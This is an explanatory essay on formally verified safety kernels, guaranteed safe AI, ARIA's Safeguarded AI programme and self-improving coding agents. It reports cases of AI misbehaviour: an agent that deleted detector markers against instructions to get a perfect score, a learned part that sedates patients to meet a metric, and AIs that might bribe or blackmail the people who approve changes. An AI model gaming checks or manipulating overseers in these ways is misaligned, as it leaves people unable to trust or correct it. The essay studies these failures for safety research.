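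People still have to decide what to prove. For the programming-language paper, Lean checked the proofs, but the researchers compared the definitions and theorem statements with the paper themselves. Lean could not have detected that it had proved the wrong theorem. Category Labs likewise begins with a precise definition of correctness, which has to rule out everything that people would consider a bug.

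Experts can get this wrong even for a published standard. In February 2026, during a public dispute with Cryspen, Symbolic Software reported three bugs in Cryspen's verified cryptography library (Symbolic Software, 2026). One was in a correctness proof that the documentation described as complete, and the other two were in the specification.

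## Would a proved kernel make the whole AI safe?

Suppose designers overcome all the logical problems, write a correct kernel and choose true axioms of arithmetic. Every action the kernel approves will then meet the specification, provided that its assumptions about the world hold and its hardware works. That leaves little to worry about with two registers, but if the machine gives drugs to hospital patients, a patient can still die even when the proof is valid.

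### Between the proof and the patient

A painkiller pump might have a kernel that accepts a dosing plan only if it comes with a proof that the patient's body will never hold more than 25 mg of the drug. The proof uses a model in which the body clears half of the drug every four hours. If the AI proposes 10 mg every four hours, the amount after each dose is 10 mg, 15 mg, 17.5 mg and so on, never reaching 20 mg, so the kernel approves the plan.

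The specification may not express what people want. If the patient also takes sleeping pills, 20 mg of the painkiller may be enough to stop their breathing, but the specification covers only one drug. Cryptographers have made similar omissions. MIRI gives the example of an early version of RSA encryption. In 1998, a researcher showed how to attack it by studying the error messages it returned. A hostile learned part could get similar clues about gaps in the specification from the kernel's refusals.

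The model may also be wrong. If the patient has failing kidneys and needs twelve hours to clear half of the drug, the fourth dose will bring the amount in the body to about 29 mg, and with continued doses it will approach 48 mg. The proof is still valid, but it assumes a patient who clears the drug faster.

Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of their hardware (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, 2024). In one such attack, called rowhammer, a program accesses one row of memory cells so rapidly that it flips bits in a neighbouring row. In binary, 25 is 011001, and flipping the first bit gives 111001, which is 57. The verified code would then faithfully enforce a limit of 57 mg instead of 25 mg.

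Even if all of this works, the learned part still chooses among the plans that pass. Suppose the hospital trained it to reduce how often patients press the call button, and it has learned that heavily sedated patients rarely do. It proposes 12 mg every four hours for everyone, whether or not they are in pain. The amount in a patient's body never reaches 24 mg, so each plan comes with a valid proof and the kernel, which checks doses but not the reasons for them, accepts it. The designers could forbid more sedation than a patient needs, but they would then have to define need, which is another specification problem.

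The learned part may also affect people in other ways. If it writes the notes that nurses read, it can persuade a nurse to give an injection by hand. Demski's concern about agents hidden inside a learned system also applies, since such an agent needs only one route that bypasses the kernel.

### Putting a kernel in every dangerous machine

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes closing those routes by building proof checks into the machines an AI could use to do harm. Its "provable contract" is secure hardware that, like the register kernel, carries out an action only after checking that the action meets a formal specification. Tegmark and Omohundro want such contracts in drones, DNA synthesisers, chip factories and the processors that run AI.

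They illustrate this with a terrorist group that wants an AI's help to make and release a virus. The AI that designs molecules would need a proof that its design was safe for people. The data centre would run only certified programs, the synthesiser would need another proof before making any DNA, and the drones would need one before flying. The attack fails if any one of these checks works, so the designers don't have to anticipate everything the AI might think of.

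These contracts can be updated, unlike a fixed kernel. A "meta-contract" sets the conditions, such as a particular voting procedure, for changing another contract. This lets people repair a bad specification, but it also gives an AI a reason to influence the voters. Tegmark and Omohundro warn that AIs could persuade, bribe or blackmail small groups who hold dangerous powers.

They also expect that the powerful systems people deploy will generally not be neural networks. A network would learn how to do a task, and another AI would turn what the network had learned into ordinary code with a proof. The AI could write the code and the proof, but not the proof checker, which can be as short as 300 lines. In a small example from Tegmark's *Provably Safe AI* (2023), researchers trained a network to add binary numbers, automatically extracted a Python program from it, and proved that the program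 adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data.

Tools for this have improved quickly. In a second talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) reported that when people wrote only the specification, AI produced the code and proof for 82% of tasks in the programming language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. Unlike addition, though, most of what a large network knows has no obvious specification. Tegmark and Omohundro also concede that an AI may need roughly human-level intelligence before it can turn all its own knowledge into code, which may be too late. As an alternative, they propose having a separate AI study the network from outside.

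Tegmark and Omohundro base their argument that only proof is enough on Gödel's completeness theorem, which is different from his incompleteness theorems. It states that any statement true in every structure where some axioms hold can be proved from those axioms. They infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful AI may find that way.

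A program can be safe even if its safety can't be proved in a given formal system. Peano arithmetic (PA) can't prove the safety of a program that does harm only if it finds a contradiction in PA, because the search succeeds in some structures that satisfy PA's axioms but contain infinite numbers. No attacker can make a real computer behave like those structures. Tegmark and Omohundro avoid this difficulty by pointing out that real computers have finitely many states, so in principle one could prove any true safety property by checking every case. But that proof might be too long for anyone to produce, and a flaw might be just as hard to find. Their argument is a good reason to build systems with short safety proofs, but it doesn't show that every system without one will fail.

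### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues describe a wider family of designs, which they call guaranteed safe AI. Each has three parts:

| Part | What it provides | In the pump |
|---|---|---|
| World model | A mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect the world | The body clears half of the drug every four hours |
| Safety specification | A mathematical description of which effects are acceptable | The body never holds more than 25 mg |
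| Verifier | A proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, that holds within the model | 10 mg every four hours stays below 25 mg |

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks the options for the world model, the specification and the verifier by how much safety each would provide if it worked. For world models, the lowest level is having none, and a higher level is a model that experts have fully audited. At the top level, the specification holds in every possible world, so no model is needed. The register gate comes close to that level because its proof assumes almost nothing about the world outside the computer. The most ambitious specification would encode everything people might want in every situation. Verifiers range from informal tests to proofs short enough for people to read.

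A verifier can give a strong guarantee even when the model is uncertain. The pump's designers could require a proof that covers every patient who takes two to twelve hours to clear half of the drug. A plan of 5 mg every four hours would pass, because even the slowest of these patients would never have more than about 24 mg in the body. But a typical patient would never have more than 10 mg, half as much as under the original plan. A patient who needs twenty hours would still go over the limit. Widening the model's range therefore protects more people but makes the pump less useful, and patients outside that range are still unprotected.

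Dalrymple and colleagues propose a similar approach to human behaviour. They doubt that anyone could build a model of people that is both accurate and understandable, so they suggest listing possible behaviours and proving the system safe for each. The list might have to be very long for an AI that talks to people, because a person can respond to a message in many ways.

They also give a simple formula for errors in the model. If the model has at most an ε chance of being wrong at each step, a proof covering n steps justifies at least (1 − ε)ⁿ confidence that the system will stay safe. With an ε of 0.1% a day, that is only about 69% over a year. So an imperfect model can bring back the separate chance of disaster at each step that Yudkowsky wanted proofs to remove.

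Monitoring can catch some of these errors. After the second dose, the model predicts 15 mg, but the patient with failing kidneys has about 18 mg. A blood test then would reveal the problem before the fourth dose. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend such checks, along with a trustworthy backup for systems that can't simply stop. They also suggest approving a system for a limited period, so that each proof has to cover less time.

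### Can anyone specify harm?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even with a world model and a specification, "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around". Someone still has to show that the model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would prefer people to work directly on the threats that concern them.

Moving the problem into written assumptions can still help. A doctor who reads that the body clears half of the drug every four hours can object that some patients take longer, but nobody can find that assumption by reading a neural network's weights. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly argue that regulators and the public can challenge a written assumption before anyone relies on it.

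Critics also argue that the world is too complicated to model well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety depends on beliefs about the world, and theirs at least makes them explicit. They add that an AI can be a serious danger only if it can make complicated plans that work, which would mean that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This second reply is weaker, because an AI has to predict the effects of only one harmful plan to carry it out, while designers who want to guarantee safety need a model they can check that covers every plan the AI might choose.

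*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes Goertzel, who doubts that a "provably safe" AGI is feasible, partly because a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. This risk seems minor for a hospital pump. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that current theories are accurate enough in many domains, and that a specification can require the system to stay within those domains. They are more concerned about facts that can't be derived from physics alone. For example, whether a molecule is poisonous depends on details of human cells that people have to learn from observation.

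In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues on practical grounds that strong guarantees against major AI threats are unlikely in the near term, and that engineers have understood the limits of verification for decades. A commenter on the article distinguishes between proving that a program can resist attacks and proving that it is no threat to anything else. The second proof would have to account for every way the rest of the world could be harmed. The commenter gives the example of an attack on the database program MySQL that consisted entirely of normal interactions. A check on individual actions would have approved them all, because each one looked innocent.

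Tegmark and Omohundro's design deals with the MySQL example by verifying the target instead of the attacker. It is fairly easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. If the database's designers prove this, they don't need a list of attacks. The same approach could work for locks and laboratory equipment. But people can't replace their own minds with verified ones, and nobody has a specification for when an AI is manipulating a person.

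Designers often replace a vague idea such as harm with something they can measure, and a powerful AI may then find actions that satisfy the measure but cause harm. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this risk but note that most other approaches to AI safety also have to formalise what an AI should aim for. They add that a whole system can be easier to specify than its parts. It is hard to define what it means for a car's vision system to recognise a pedestrian correctly, but much easier to require that the car doesn't hit anyone.

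MIRI accepted most of these limits in 2013. It said that no AI can be "provably friendly" in the strongest sense, because people can never be certain that the specification includes everything they care about or that the proof has no errors. In 2007, for instance, cryptographers published a digital signature scheme with a four-page security proof, and two years later others broke the scheme and exposed a mistake in the proof. Computer-checked proofs greatly reduce the risk of such mistakes, but not the risk that the specification leaves something out. The first half of MIRI's slogan was "If we prove it correct, it might work", and the second half was that an AI without such a proof certainly would not. The second half is much harder to defend, since engineers have built many reliable machines without a formal proof.

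### What the British programme now aims for

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple started at ARIA, the British research funder. Its original 2024 plan was to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that people should deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its actions. In May 2026, Ammann wrote in the programme's new plan, *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on this had become less likely.

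AI had also improved faster than expected. ARIA had set aside £18 million to train specialised AI to write formal models and proofs, but Dalrymple came to expect that general-purpose AI would soon have many of these abilities anyway. The programme moved the money into tools that help people and AI agents write and check formal models. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme also cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Ammann took over as director.

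In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple chose a formally verified firewall as the likely first demonstration. Power grids and water systems now use the internet to send signals that once travelled through dedicated wires, and the firewall could protect those connections. Building one is a much smaller goal than building a gatekeeper for all powerful AI, but it avoids the hardest links in the chain because a firewall's specification is mostly about data inside computers.

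Ammann expects the remaining uncertainty to concentrate in the specifications and assumptions as AI takes over finding proofs. The programme therefore also funds ways to help people examine both, such as tools that show surprising cases a specification would allow.

### A self-improving AI with a fixed core

Today's self-improving agents also keep some parts fixed, though their designers rely on tests instead of proofs. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) started with a simple agent that wrote code using a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent could edit its own program, including its tools and instructions, but not the language model.

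The system repeats four steps:

1. It picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. That agent studies records of its own test results and proposes an improvement to its program.
3. It edits a copy of the program to make a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, up from 20% for the first agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves better editing tools and started making several attempts at a problem and choosing the best. These changes also helped with other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the improved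 one 59.5%.

Zhang and colleagues think it is impossible in practice to prove that most such changes are useful. A new testing tool may help one language model and hinder another, and nobody can work out from the code which will happen. The line of agents that led to the best SWE-bench agent also included two that scored lower than their parents, and a system that required a higher score at every step would have rejected both.

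The language model, the tests and the rules for managing the archive all stayed fixed. Zhang and colleagues then used the same system on a different problem. The language model sometimes faked tool use by writing out an invented command and result. To detect this, the researchers had the program insert special markers whenever the model really used a tool, so any markers in the model's own text had to be imitations. An agent could score up to 2 points, one of them for showing no sign of faked tool use, and one agent got both points without solving the problem.

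One agent earned 1.67 points by honest means, partly by removing invented results from the text. Another scored 2 after only two modifications to the original program. It had deleted the code that inserted the markers, despite an instruction not to change them. The language model then had no markers to imitate, so the detector found nothing wrong. The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and they found this kind of cheating was more common when the code was visible.

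The agent altered the program that supplied the detector's evidence, not the detector itself, so keeping the detector fixed was no protection. A kernel could fail in the same way if the learned part controls the sensors that the kernel's proofs depend on. The detector also treated a lack of evidence of cheating as success, which a kernel need not do. A kernel that required positive proof of real tool use would have rejected the agent once the markers disappeared.

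Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring a part of the system that nobody can modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest. This is close to the kernel proposal, but they don't say what it would check.

### Who evaluates the evaluator?

Researchers have since allowed agents to change more of the system. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent partly by how well its descendants perform. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), the Hyperagents and Gödel Agent systems let agents edit the procedure that produces modifications.

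A fixed test limits all such systems. Once every agent does well on it, the scores no longer show which changes are improvements. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues tried to overcome this in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) by improving the evaluators along with the agents. Each evaluator stays fixed for a period to give the agents a stable target. At the end of the period, the system compares the evaluator with new candidates on a set of examples with known answers, and replaces it only if a candidate is clearly better. When it does, it erases all the old evaluator's scores.

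In one experiment, agents wrote scientific papers and AI reviewers judged them. A separate panel of four AI reviewers accepted 40.5% of the papers by the new system's best writer, compared with 21.8% for a writer trained with a fixed evaluator. But one reviewer on the panel accepted 86% of the best writer's papers and another accepted 5%, so it isn't clear how much the papers had improved.

Iacob and colleagues also found that AI reviewers were up to 1.91 times as likely to accept an AI-written paper as a human-written one. They rewarded a new reviewer for rejecting AI-written papers that an old one had accepted, and the new reviewer held both kinds of paper to a similar standard. It couldn't reject everything, because that would have lowered its score on the examples with known answers.

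Those examples never change. Iacob and colleagues regard them as necessary to stop the evaluators from drifting, but admit that the examples tie the system to whatever they can measure. *Deconstructing Superintelligence* (Perrier, 2026) argues more generally that whatever makes a change must itself stay the same, at least while the change takes place. It also cites earlier research that found only two options for a real Gödel machine, either an endless series of evaluators or an evaluator that its designers simply declare fixed. Goertzel faced the same choice with GOLEM's goal evaluator.

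Current systems therefore support one part of the kernel proposal, since even designers who want everything to evolve have kept something fixed. They provide much less evidence that a fixed part will keep the rest behaving as intended. The examples in the paper-writing experiment can keep a reviewer from becoming less accurate on them, but they can't ensure that the agents write papers anyone needs.

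### Must anyone solve self-improvement in advance?

Christiano doubts that safe self-improvement needs a special solution before human-level AI arrives. In Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, he imagines an AI that shares its makers' values and estimates consequences as well as they do. It can evaluate building a successor as it would any other action, by estimating how good the results would be. It doesn't need an axiom that its conclusions are true. People trust their own judgement because of their experience with it, and he thinks an AI should treat its own judgement like a wise colleague's, as strong evidence, which new facts can still overturn.

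He thinks researchers who fear a billion risky modifications should count only the changes that matter, which may number in the tens. Ten improvements of 30% each would make an AI almost 14 times as productive at designing AI, and by then it would have made its makers' earlier work obsolete. To keep the total risk over 30 changes below 1%, each could carry a risk of about one in 3,000. Establishing that with 95% confidence would take about 9,000 trials without a failure, compared with 300 billion for a billion changes.

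Those trials help only if a dangerous change would show up in them. Christiano expects that errors will rarely leave an AI working normally while subtly changing its aims, and he suggests that older versions could watch their successors for trouble. The agent that deleted the markers is slight evidence against relying on this, because its score improved as it defeated the test. But the researchers discovered what it had done, and their archive recorded the change that caused it.

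Christiano also holds that AI design generally involves no adversary searching for unlikely flaws. The kernel proposal assumes that the learned part may be such an adversary. His argument starts with an AI that already shares its makers' values, and makers who were sure of that would have little need for a kernel. The argument is a good reason not to put the Löbian obstacle ahead of other safety problems, but it doesn't help designers who can't tell what their AI is trying to do.
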